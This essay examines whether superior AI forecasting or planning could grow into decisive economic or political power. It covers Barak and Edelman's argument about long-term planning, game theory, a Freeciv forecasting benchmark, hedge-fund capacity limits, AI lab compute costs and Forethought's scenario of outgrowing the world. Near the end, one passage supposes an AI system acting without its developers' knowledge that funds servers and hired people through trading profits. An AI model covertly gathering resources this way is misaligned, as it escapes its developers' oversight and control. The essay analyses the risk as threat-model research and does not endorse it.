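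They argue mainly from a curve of forecasting error against time, which they drew as an illustration, without data. The error rises as events become more distant, then levels off where nobody can beat a simple rule of thumb.

| How far ahead | Error of a simple rule | Error of a brilliant forecaster | Benefit of brilliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near | Low | Low | Small |
| Middle | High | Much lower | Large |
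| Far | High | High | None |

Philip Tetlock advises forecasters to skip "clocklike" questions, which a simple rule can answer, and "cloud-like" ones, which even sophisticated models can't answer, and to spend their effort on the questions in between.

Weather forecasts follow this pattern, and the experts in Tetlock's long study of political forecasts roughly followed it too. But the curve has no time scale, so if the useful range ends after one year for the best human forecasters, it might end after two years or 20 for a superhuman one. The argument also applies only to things that become unpredictable. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy objected that wealth and technology have kept growing over long periods, so a planner can aim for more of both without predicting the details. Barak replied that a simple rule can already predict such trends, and that the rest is mostly noise.

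Barak and Edelman consider a contest between an AI that makes long-term plans and people who use AI for short-term work. They imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. Both firms have equally good engineers, so the AI firm wins only if its strategy is much better.

They also thought long-term planners would be hard to train. Suppose an AI gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. It will finish a 10-step task about 60% of the time, but a 100-step task only 0.6% of the time, so it will rarely get any reward to learn from.

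### The test scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman compare the test scores of men in various Swedish occupations as evidence that long-range decisions depend less on raw intelligence. The data come from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), which used the tests that about 90% of Swedish men took at 18 or 19 for military service. Scores run from 1 to 9, with 5 for the middle fifth of the population and 9 for the top 4%.

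| Occupation | Average test score | Yearly earnings (kronor) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executive, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675,000 |
| Chief executive, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executive, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926,000 |
| Mayor | 6.2 | 679,000 |
| Member of parliament | 6.4 | 802,000 |
| Lawyer or judge | 6.8 | 568,000 |
| Academic political scientist | 6.8 | 513,000 |
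| Academic economist | 7.0 | 530,000 |
| Doctor | 7.4 | 640,000 |

Chief executives of large companies earn three times as much as doctors but score lower on cognitive tests. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population.

But companies and voters don't choose leaders for their test scores alone. The military also had psychologists interview the better scorers and rate them for leadership. Dal Bó and colleagues found that academic economists and political scientists had among the lowest leadership scores of the occupations they compared, while chief executives, mayors and members of parliament scored higher. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) found that Swedish chief executives differed from other highly skilled professionals most in non-cognitive ability.

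When a job requires several talents, the people who get it will usually be good at all of them but not the best at any. Suppose a country has three million working men, so 3,000 are in the top 0.1% for intelligence. If a chief executive also has to be in the top 5% for leadership and the top 5% for relevant experience, and these traits are unrelated, only seven or eight of those 3,000 qualify. In the Swedish data, intelligence and leadership correlated at 0.34, so the real number would be somewhat higher. Most large companies would still have to hire someone with a lower test score, even if intelligence helped every chief executive a great deal.

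The data also contain some evidence against diminishing returns. Larger companies have chief executives with higher scores. Adams and colleagues found that pay rose almost linearly with cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height, although the correlations were fairly low.

A more basic problem is that the differences between people may be tiny compared with the difference between a person and a much more capable machine. Even if a score of 7 is little better than a 6 for running a company, we still don't know what a system could do with a million times as much information. Edelman later agreed that the comparison of chief executives might be the weakest point in the essay.

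### An AI adviser or an AI chief executive

In Barak and Edelman's comparison, an AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and explains how the decision would improve something people can measure. The adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The human chief executive can understand the reasoning, make the decision and check whether market share rises.

An AI chief executive would choose a whole strategy that no one could explain briefly. Barak and Edelman compare it to a chess program that sacrifices its queen because it has found a good answer to every possible reply. The full explanation would be an enormous tree of moves and countermoves, and the sacrifice would work only if the program carried the plan through to the end. A company's board would have to trust such a strategy blindly, and Barak and Edelman think sensible directors wouldn't. They also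 expect such elaborate plans to fail in the real world, which is much less predictable than chess.

This is a good objection to one kind of AI chief executive, but an AI could also run a company through simple plans that it explained and revised. Its advantage might come from knowing more about the company. One reader who commented on Barak and Edelman's essay on the forum LessWrong estimated that Jeff Bezos could read perhaps 1,000 pages of reports a day when he ran Amazon. An AI could read tens of millions of times as much, including records of individual customers' behaviour, and might notice opportunities that no summary would include.

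Barak and Edelman could answer that AI advisers would find the same opportunities and report them. But if the advisers also compare the opportunities and recommend what to do, the human chief executive may have little left to decide. Together, the short-term advisers would then amount to a long-term AI planner. Barak's best reply is that people choose leaders partly because they trust them to share their interests, so an AI might have to be far better than a human to get the job.

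### Revising a plan as news arrives

A firm can follow a ten-year plan without forecasting ten years ahead, because it can change the plan along the way. Suppose two firms compete over a decision every month for ten years, and one predicts the next month well enough to win 55% of the time. If every month counts equally and the results are independent, that firm has about an 84% chance of winning more months than its rival, without ever having to predict more than a month ahead.

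A better forecaster can therefore win a long contest even though forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look. But part of Barak and Edelman's argument still holds, because a human chief executive who rented the same monthly forecasts would do just as well. The advantage then depends on whether rivals can get equally good short-range forecasts and act on them as fast. The example also assumes that the loser doesn't learn from its mistakes. If the firm's advantage faded to nothing over the first three years, its chance of finishing ahead would be much closer to even.

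A reader commenting on Barak's site objected that an AI needs only one situation in which clever long-range strategy gives it a large advantage, while Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such situation. The objection is logically sound, because their evidence concerns typical cases. Another reader pointed out that predicting slightly further ahead than an opponent can decide a war.

Before the Normandy landings, Allied meteorologists predicted a short break in the storms on 6 June 1944, while German forecasters, who had fewer observations from the Atlantic, expected the bad weather to continue. The Allies landed that day, while Erwin Rommel, who commanded the defence of the coast, was at home for his wife's birthday. The forecast would have been worth very little if the Allies had not already had thousands of ships and more than 150,000 troops ready to use it.

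An AI that waits for one decisive opportunity also has to recognise it beforehand. If it acts on a false one, its rivals may learn what it is trying to do and take away its resources.

### What progress since 2022 changes

Learning from rewards has achieved a good deal since November 2022, when Barak and Edelman could say in their essay that it had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. By April 2026, AI systems had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three hours, and developers had trained them partly by rewarding success on tasks with many steps.

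Their calculation about dead ends explains how this became possible. Modern systems start from a language model that already contains a lot of information about how to do the task. If that information cuts the chance of a dead end from 5% to 0.1% per step, the system will finish a 100-step task about 90% of the time and get plenty of rewards to learn from.

Success on longer tasks is weaker evidence about long-term strategy. Someone can test a program or check a proof once the AI has finished, so Barak and Edelman would still call most of these tasks short-term. They had predicted that AI would become very good at short-term tasks. The tasks also had no opponent trying to make the AI fail. A company that wants to learn which ten-year strategies work still has to wait ten years for each result, unless it can simulate the strategies realistically.

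But their division between the two kinds of task is not always clear. One reader cited Richard Hamilton's programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. For years nobody could tell whether the programme would succeed, until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Some mathematical research therefore also involves long-range strategy, and AI systems that solve very hard problems may be learning some of that strategy.

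### Holmes, Moriarty and the minimax theorem

An intelligent opponent limits how well one can predict, even a short time ahead. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern illustrated this with an Arthur Conan Doyle story in which Professor Moriarty is chasing Sherlock Holmes. Holmes takes a train from London to Dover, where he can escape to the Continent, and the train stops at Canterbury on the way. If Holmes expects Moriarty to go to Dover, he should get out at Canterbury. But if Moriarty expects that, he should go to Canterbury, and then Holmes should stay on to Dover. Each can always try to think one step further than the other, so the reasoning never ends.

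The mathematician John von Neumann proved in the same year that such contests have a solution if the players can choose at random. The simplest case is matching pennies. One player hides a coin showing heads or tails, and the other wins by guessing which. If the hider shows heads with probability *h* and the guesser says heads with probability *g*, the guesser is right with probability

*gh* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *h*)

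When *h* is one half, this equals one half whatever *g* is. So someone who understood the hider's personality perfectly would do no better than someone who always said heads.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem covers every two-player game with a finite number of strategies in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If *A* is the table of payoffs to the first player, and *p* and *q* are the probabilities with which the two players choose their moves, then

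max over *p* of min over *q* of *pᵀAq* = min over *q* of max over *p* of *pᵀAq*

The left side is the highest average payoff the first player can guarantee, even if the second player knows *p* exactly. The right side is the lowest average payoff the second player can hold the first player to. Because the two are equal, neither player can gain by predicting how the other will randomise.

In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern assigned points to the outcomes of the chase. Moriarty gets 100 points for catching Holmes and loses 50 if Holmes escapes to the Continent. If Moriarty goes to Dover while Holmes gets out at Canterbury, the chase continues and Moriarty gets 0.

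| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets out at Canterbury |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty gets out at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

Moriarty should go to Dover with a probability of 60%. He then expects 40 points if Holmes goes to Dover (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50) and 40 if Holmes gets out at Canterbury (0.4 × 100). Holmes should go to Dover with a probability of 40%, which limits Moriarty's expected score to the same 40 points.

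Moriarty would get 100 points if Holmes always made the same choice and Moriarty could predict it, but he gets only 40 on average if Holmes randomises correctly. Even then, Moriarty catches Holmes 48% of the time, because the situation favours Moriarty. A rival with more money or better technology could similarly win most contests without being able to predict anyone.

### How people and machines play in practice

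People are bad at choosing randomly. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a machine with almost no memory that played matching pennies by looking for patterns, such as whether people switched after a loss. It won 5,218 of 9,795 games, or 53%, which at even odds is a profit of about 6.5 cents per dollar bet. A modern AI could presumably find more patterns, but it would have no advantage over opponents who chose by tossing a coin.

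Experts come closer to the theory. Mark Walker and John Wooders (2001) found that top tennis players in major matches won about the same share of points whether they served to one side or the other, as the theorem predicts. But the players switched sides slightly too often, so a very observant opponent could have gained a little.

In 2015 Michael Bowling and his colleagues came very close to solving a much more complicated game, the two-player form of Texas hold'em poker with fixed bet sizes. Even an opponent who knew their program's strategy exactly could expect to win only about a thousandth of a big blind (the larger compulsory opening bet) per hand. A lifetime of play would be too short to distinguish that edge from luck.

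In 2017, Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player, no-limit poker. It won an average of nearly 15 big blinds per 100 hands. Libratus approximated the minimax strategy and didn't try to model its particular opponents. The professionals compared notes each evening to look for weaknesses, and overnight the program repaired the ones they had exploited most.

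A minimax player breaks even at matching pennies whatever the opponent does, but can win at poker because poker players can make mistakes, such as calling too often with a weak hand, that lose money even against someone who isn't looking for them. A superior player therefore profits as long as opponents make mistakes, but two perfect players who took turns in each seat would break even.

Superhuman players can have weaknesses. In 2022 researchers trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. Their program was a poor player in general, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by surrounding stones in a way that KataGo misjudged. A strong amateur learned this strategy and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. So an opponent needs to find only one exploitable situation, and many people would have a reason to search for one if an AI became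 dominant.

None of these games is much like an economy. The minimax guarantee requires two players, known payoffs and directly opposed interests, while firms have many rivals and can often gain by cooperating. A firm can randomise the timing of a sale, but it can't hide a factory for the years it takes to build. Better prediction should help more against rivals whose moves are slow and visible than it does in matching pennies.

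### Why a planner needs causal forecasts

To choose between actions, a planner has to know what each would lead to, including how rivals would respond. A price cut that looks profitable may lose money if every competitor matches it. Conditional forecasts can be accurate and still lead to the wrong decision. Firms often cut prices when demand is weak, so a forecaster might correctly predict that sales will be low if a firm cuts its prices, even though sales could be lower still without the cut.

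Astral Codex Ten uses an election to illustrate the problem. Suppose somebody asks in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. A bad economy under a Republican president could help the Democrats win and then continue into 2027. The conditional forecast would then make a Democratic win look harmful to the economy even if it had no effect.

Here is the example with invented numbers, in which the winner makes no difference to the economy.

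| Economy in 2026 | Probability | Chance that the Democrats win | Chance of a bad economy in 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| Good | 50% | 40% | 20% |

The Democrats win 60% of the time, and two-thirds of their wins happen in a bad economy. If they win, the chance of a bad economy in 2027 is therefore 2/3 × 70% + 1/3 × 20%, or 53%. If the Republicans win, the same calculation gives 33%. Both forecasts are correct, but a voter would be wrong to attribute any of the roughly 20-point difference to electing Democrats.

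A causal forecast predicts what would happen if someone changed the result of the election and nothing else beforehand. Statisticians write this as P(*Y* | do(*X*)), to distinguish it from the conditional forecast P(*Y* | *X*). If *z* stands for the state of the economy in 2026, and nothing else affects both the vote and the later economy, then

P(*Y* | do(*X*)) = Σ P(*Y* | *X*, *z*) P(*z*)

where the sum covers every value of *z*. This weights a bad 2026 economy by its overall probability of 50%, and not by the two-thirds that applies when the Democrats win. The chance of a bad economy in 2027 is then 45% whoever wins.

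Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that an AI could build causal forecasts this way from many conditional ones. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human forecaster, but an AI could cover them with a moderate amount of computing. At least one company is trying something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works.

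More computing power doesn't determine which variables the forecaster should include. A forecaster who leaves out a common cause, such as a war that affects both the vote and the economy, will still get the wrong answer. So will one who holds constant something that the decision changes. For example, a new government might affect the economy by changing business confidence, so a forecaster who compared only cases with equal confidence after the election would miss that effect.

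The AI systems that did badly in the institute's earlier test of ordinary conditional questions seemed not to fully understand conditionals. The experts expected gradual improvement but wouldn't guess whether current systems were better or worse at them than the average smart person.

### Testing forecasts in Freeciv

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) provides a way to score forecasts of what would have happened if a planner had chosen differently. It uses Freeciv, a computer game in which civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight one another. To check such forecasts, a researcher can save a game, change one thing and play it again.

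Language models received a report on each of 11 games at turn 60, with maps and about 300 lines of figures. They then forecast events up to 210 turns later, such as whether the Komi, a civilisation with about 19 cities, would have more than 25 by turn 240. The models made almost no mistakes on questions about the report, so their forecasting errors didn't come from misreading it.

The results allow a rough test of Barak and Edelman's curve. Lee and colleagues calculated how closely 31 models' accuracy on yes-or-no questions matched their scores on an index of general ability that combines many AI benchmarks.

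| Turns ahead | Correlation between ability and accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 0.63 |
| 60 | 0.43 |
| 90 | 0.42 |
| 120 | 0.34 |
| 150 | 0.29 |
| 180 | 0.46 |
| 210 | 0.56 |

Up to 150 turns, the models' ability matters less the further ahead they predict, as Barak and Edelman would expect. Beyond that it matters more again, possibly because a few civilisations have pulled far ahead by late in the game, which makes some outcomes easier to predict. But with only 31 models, each correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.3, so both the fall and the rise could be due to chance. The correlations also show only how consistently the more able models did better, not by how much.

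The models' long-range errors were partly avoidable. Nine of the models had an average Brier score of 0.205 at 30 turns, but at 150 turns it was 0.287, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by answering 50% every time. They also greatly underestimated the risk of very bad outcomes. About half the time, in the most distant forecasts, a civilisation's treasury ended up below a level that the models had given it only a 10% chance of falling below. A forecaster who admitted more uncertainty would have beaten them, so their scores don't show where the limit of prediction lies.

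To test causal forecasts, Lee and colleagues changed a civilisation's government to a republic in some saved games and gave it 500 gold in others. They then asked models for forecasts both with and without telling them about the change. All nine models forecast the altered games better when told about the change, by 0.01 to 0.06 points. This is some evidence that models can reason about the effects of an action, although the gains were small.

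Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, did much worse. Its Brier score was 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when the question contained an "if" that changed nothing. When the question was about the switch to a republic, its score rose to 0.360, which is far worse than it would have got by answering 50% every time. Lee and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the model responded to the content of the change, not just the conditional wording.

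These were small pilot tests of models from 2025, and they didn't use the search tools or multiple models that today's best forecasting systems rely on. The other civilisations in Freeciv follow fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that skill at forecasting them may not carry over to opponents who adapt.

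## Could a limited edge still grow into decisive power?

A trading edge that works only on a limited amount of money would take thousands of years to make anyone dominant. Its owner might still become powerful sooner by spending the profits on something else, such as computing power or political influence.

### Eighteen years or fifteen thousand

Renaissance's Medallion fund averaged 66% a year before fees and has stayed at about $10 billion. If it could reinvest all its profits at that rate, $10 billion would grow to $100 trillion in about 18 years. If it could never earn 66% on more than $10 billion, it would make $6.6 billion a year and take about 15,000 years to earn $100 trillion.

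Even $100 trillion is less than a year of world output. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts output at $118 trillion in 2025 and projects $126 trillion for 2026. The World Bank's 2025 figure, in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026), is almost the same. World wealth is several times larger. The wealth bands in UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026) add up to about $518 trillion of personal wealth at the end of 2025, in 56 markets that hold over 92% of the world's total. A fund with $100 trillion would own about a fifth of that, and the owners of the rest could still act together. Without a limit, the fund would need only two more years to own half. With a limit, it would take about 39,000 years in all.

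The table shows what happens if the fund can use more money. It starts with $10 billion, grows at 66% a year until it reaches the limit on how much it can use, and then earns the same profit every year.

| Money that can earn 66% | Yearly profit at the limit | Share of 2026 world output | Time to reach $100 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 billion | $6.6 billion | 0.005% | 15,000 years |
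| $100 billion | $66 billion | 0.05% | 1,500 years |
| $1 trillion | $660 billion | 0.5% | 160 years |
| $10 trillion | $6.6 trillion | 5% | 27 years |
| No limit | – | – | 18 years |

A fund with ten or even a hundred times Medallion's capacity would still be far too small for decisive power. A thousand times would be enough, but other investors would have to keep trading with the fund while losing roughly 5% of world output to it every year.

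These figures hold only if the fund's owner leaves the profits idle. If the owner invested them at an ordinary return of 5% a year after inflation, even the smallest capacity would produce $100 trillion in about 136 years. But the world economy would grow too. The IMF expects growth of 3.1% in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). After 136 years at that rate, $100 trillion would be only about 1% of a year's world output.

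### Ways to use more money

Trading in more markets raises capacity only if the edge works in each one. Medallion already holds thousands of positions at once, so its owners would need to find roughly a thousand times as many equally good opportunities.

Better forecasts would also help, though it is hard to say how much. Under the square-root law of price impact, the profit on a trade rises with the cube of the edge, so an edge 4.6 times as large would yield about a hundred times the profit. In Kyle's model the gain is much smaller, because market makers adjust to a better-informed trader. Market makers would probably notice the improvement over several years, so Kyle's model seems the better guide to a long attempt at dominance.

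A fund can also hold its investments for longer. Take a share that typically moves 2% a day, with $100 million of daily trading. A trader who predicts a rise of 0.5% every day can use about $9 million and earn about 42% a year on it. A trader who predicts a rise of 10% over a year can use about $3.5 billion, but buying that much raises the price so far that the prediction adds only 3.3% to the return. The second trader makes about 30 times as much money, at less than a tenth of the rate. Medallion's return is therefore a poor guide to what a much larger fund could earn. Researchers have tested the law only on orders far smaller than $3.5 billion, so the exact figures in this example mean little.

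Buying whole companies or land avoids the daily limits of the stock market, but the purchases take months, and sellers usually know their assets better than the buyer does. For example, a superior forecaster would have to predict a factory's future more accurately than the family that has run it for 30 years.

Founding a company can make someone much richer than trading can, because a company can create new wealth and doesn't need somebody to lose a bet. Billionaires in financial services, who include bankers and cryptocurrency investors as well as traders, had $2.3 trillion in 2025, according to The European's *Global billionaire wealth hits record as relocation and inheritance accelerate, UBS finds*. That was about 15% of the $15.8 trillion held by all billionaires, according to Zawya's *UBS Billionaire Ambitions Report 2025*.

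But founding companies hasn't brought anyone close to dominance either. All the world's billionaires together own about 3% of the personal wealth that UBS counts. OpenAI, one of the fastest-growing companies in history, was worth about $852 billion in March 2026, or less than 0.2% of that wealth. A founder also needs engineers, customers and a product that works, so superior prediction would be only one of several reasons for the founder's success.

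### Rules, taxes and confiscation

Financial regulation makes a large edge harder to hide. In the United States, anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company generally has to disclose it within days, and large investment managers publish most of their American shareholdings every quarter. Rivals can use these filings to copy the trades. Regulators and exchanges also limit how many futures contracts a single trader can hold in some commodities, which restricts how much the trader can bet on a prediction.

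Counterparties can stop trading with a better predictor. Bookmakers often cut the maximum bet for customers who keep winning, and casinos throw out card counters. Stock exchanges are more anonymous, but market makers there can protect themselves by charging everyone more.

Ordinary taxes would do little to stop an unlimited fund from growing. A 30% tax on each year's profits would cut its annual growth from 66% to 46%, and it would reach $100 trillion in 24 years instead of 18. To stop its growth, a government would have to take 40% of its total wealth every year.

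Antitrust law is better at removing control than wealth. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order to break up Standard Oil, which became 34 companies. Its founder, John D. Rockefeller, kept shares in these companies and grew richer as the shares rose, but he no longer controlled the industry through one company. That would be a serious loss for anyone seeking a decisive advantage through control of production.

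Governments have also taken the profits of people who forecast correctly. In April 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt ordered Americans to hand over most of their gold coins and bullion at $20.67 an ounce. The following January, the government raised the official price to $35. People who had hoarded gold because they expected the dollar to lose value missed a gain of 69% if they obeyed the order. A better forecaster might have foreseen the order too and bought shares in gold mines, which did very well.

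One reason not to rely entirely on governments to limit a superior forecaster is that it could move its money before a new law took effect, or spend some of it on lobbying. But governments would have plenty of warning. Even with no limit on capacity, a fund that started with $10 billion would take nine years to reach $1 trillion, and another nine to reach $100 trillion.

### Silver, codebreaking and the news from Waterloo

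People who corner a market try to own so much of a commodity that everyone else has to pay their price. In 1979 the American oil heirs Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt held enormous amounts of silver and silver contracts, and the price rose from about $6 an ounce at the start of the year to about $50 in January 1980. Then the New York commodity exchange restricted purchases on credit, and soon allowed only trades that reduced existing positions. By late March the price had fallen below $11, and the brothers couldn't meet their lenders' demands. They had needed control of the supply, a lot of credit and stable rules, but within weeks the rules changed and they lost the credit.

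Wartime codebreakers have sometimes given commanders unusually detailed warning of an attack. In May 1941, the British commander on Crete knew from decrypted messages that German paratroops were coming, roughly when, and where they would land. The Germans took the island anyway, helped greatly by their control of the air. A year later, American codebreakers worked out that a Japanese fleet was heading for Midway Island. The US Navy sent three aircraft carriers to wait for it, sank four Japanese carriers and lost one of its own. The decisive difference was that the Americans had enough ships and aircraft to use what they knew, though they also had some luck.

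Like informed traders, codebreakers can reveal what they know by using it. The Allies often sent a reconnaissance plane to "discover" ships they already knew about, so that the enemy would have another explanation for the attack. Even so, the German navy added a fourth rotor to its submarines' Enigma cipher machines in February 1942, and the Allies lost most of their access to those messages for about ten months. The information also did not bring Britain lasting power. Britain finished the war with some of the best codebreakers in the world, but it had to borrow heavily from the United States.

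It is largely a legend that Nathan Rothschild, a London banker, made a fortune on the stock market by learning of Napoleon's defeat at Waterloo in 1815 before anyone else. The historian Niall Ferguson argues that Rothschild faced heavy losses from the news, because he had bought gold expecting a longer war. The Rothschilds did have unusually fast couriers, but their lasting influence depended just as much on capital, relatives in several financial centres and governments that needed loans.

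### Trading profits as seed money

A superior forecaster could become dangerous without buying the whole economy. It could trade until it had enough money to develop a decisive technology, and the limit on trading profits would then matter much less.

Profits from predicting share prices have already paid for an important AI company. Liang Wenfeng co-founded the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, which made its money by using computers to predict share prices, and he used that money to start DeepSeek in 2023. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, came close to the best American models.

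It would be much harder to repeat now. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the AI company Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Rubio-Licht (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* a company filing that lists more than $895 billion in future spending commitments, about half due before the end of 2030. OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*. The figures for Anthropic's 2025 spending and OpenAI's fundraising come from 吕 (2026), *OpenAI抢跑融资、Anthropic账单压顶*.

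The table compares these sums with Medallion's yearly profit of about $6.6 billion.

| Cost or investment | Amount | Time for Medallion to earn it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's computing, 2023 | $0.43 billion | 24 days |
| Anthropic's computing, 2025 | $7.3 billion | 13 months |
| Anthropic's computing, a year at the late 2026 rate | $40 billion | 6 years |
| OpenAI's expected use of cash, 2026 | $45 billion | 7 years |
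| OpenAI's fundraising round of March 2026 | $122 billion | 18 years |
| Anthropic's commitments up to the end of 2030 | $448 billion | 68 years |

In 2025, the most profitable hedge fund on record could still have paid for most of a leading laboratory's computing, but by the autumn of 2026 it could have paid for about a sixth. If Anthropic's spending keeps growing fourfold each year, that share will fall to about 4% a year later.

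Turning money into computing power also takes time. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports that some of the capacity Anthropic has reserved won't be available until 2028–2031, and that the company warns of chip shortages and delays in connecting data centres to the power grid. A newcomer with a few billion dollars would have to wait or outbid companies with far more money.

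Above all, people with a convincing technology don't need trading profits, because they can raise more from investors. OpenAI raised the equivalent of 18 years of Medallion's profits in a single round. Trading profits would give a laboratory more independence, because investors want a return and usually some say in how it spends their money, but a laboratory that relied on trading profits alone would fall behind.

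The argument is strongest for an actor that can't raise money from investors, such as an AI system acting without its developers' knowledge. The developer who made $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months earned enough to run Anthropic's computers for about 25 minutes. But the same sum could rent a modest number of servers for years, or pay several people to do things an AI can't. So superior prediction could help such a system get started, but after that its power would depend mainly on what else it could do.

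Buying influence costs less than building a frontier AI laboratory. George Soros's fund made about $1 billion in 1992 by betting that Britain would have to devalue the pound. Soros has since given his foundations, which support liberal causes around the world, more than $32 billion, as much as some governments spend in a year. Yet Hungary, a country of fewer than ten million people, passed a law in 2017 that led the university he had founded in Budapest to move most of its teaching to Vienna.

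Wealthy traders also oppose one another. Robert Mercer, then co-chief executive of Renaissance, was one of the biggest donors behind Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, while Jim Simons, the company's founder, gave millions to Democrats. A single owner with all of Medallion's profits could have outspent both of them many times over, but would also have drawn more opposition.

### Outgrowing everyone else

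Faster economic growth could be a more direct route to dominance. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what might happen if AI systems and robots could do all the work. A country could then use its output to build more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output, and its growth rate would rise as its economy got larger.

Forethought illustrates this with the equation

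Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. Under this equation, an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. Suppose a leading country starts with 60% of world output and doesn't trade with the rest, which grows as a single economy.

| Growth of the leader so far | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
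| None | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Tenfold | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| Hundredfold | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

If both economies grew at the same constant percentage rate, the leader would stay at 60%. A trading fund's percentage return falls as it gets bigger, whereas the percentage growth rate of the leader in the table rises with size.

For the argument to hold, the United States would first have to produce more than half of world output. It now produces only about a quarter, so the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. Forethought thinks a lead in AI might raise its share above half. Other countries could also copy its technology, as they did during the twentieth century. Forethought finds this objection fairly convincing, and thinks the leader would succeed only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop the copying. Most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth nearly as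 much as the argument assumes.

A single company would find it harder still. In Forethought's scenario, the company gets a temporary monopoly on the most advanced AI and uses it to build robots and factories that make more of themselves. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. If the company started with $1 trillion, it would need nine doublings to overtake that, reaching $512 trillion. If its monopoly lasted nine months after it reached $1 trillion, its capital would have to double every month to overtake the rest of the world in that time.

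Forethought doubted that doubling would be that fast immediately after AI reached the human level. It estimated about a year per doubling, though it later said that faster growth was more plausible than it had thought. A fund that earns 66% a year doubles its money every 16 months, which is almost as fast as that first estimate. The main difference between the two routes is that a fund needs someone to take the other side of its trades, while machines that build machines don't, and might go on doubling until they ran short of energy, materials or land. Resources in space could raise that limit, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, and Forethought suggests that a country might keep its lead permanently by seizing them.

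All this depends on technology that doesn't exist yet, and Forethought deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force. Medallion's limit, by contrast, is documented. Still, faster research and growth seem more likely than trading to lead to decisive power, because they produce the factories and weapons it requires. Better prediction would help, for example by helping researchers choose which experiments to run.

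### Who has the best forecasters?

Good AI forecasters have spread quickly so far. A hobbyist who had spent a couple of thousand dollars won the summer Metaculus Cup, and anyone can buy a forecast from a startup for a few dollars. Most of these systems rely on models that AI companies rent to the public.

The companies have a strong reason to keep renting out their best models instead of reserving them for trading, since they would lose the revenue from customers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion at a yearly rate. That is about ten times what Medallion earns from trading, though Medallion's figure is profit and Anthropic's is before very large costs. According to Rubio-Licht, Anthropic's filing says that it must achieve "significant" revenue growth to meet its spending commitments.

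A laboratory could, however, sell one model while keeping a better one for itself. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that only about a quarter of Anthropic's computing serves paying customers, and the rest goes to research and training. That leaves the company plenty of computing power for its own purposes, though it isn't evidence that anyone there uses it for trading or strategy. A reviewer of a draft for Astral Codex Ten suggested that AI companies already make strategic decisions on the advice of unreleased models. This is hearsay from somebody with minimal inside information, though it would be surprising if the companies never sought such advice.

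Such a head start would have some value. If AI forecasters keep gaining 0.9 points a month on Astral Codex Ten's scale, a laboratory six months ahead of the public would lead by about five points, roughly the gap in July 2026 between the best AI systems and professional human forecasters. The laboratory could also renew its lead with each new model. But several laboratories have models of similar strength, so their private forecasters would soon trade against one another.
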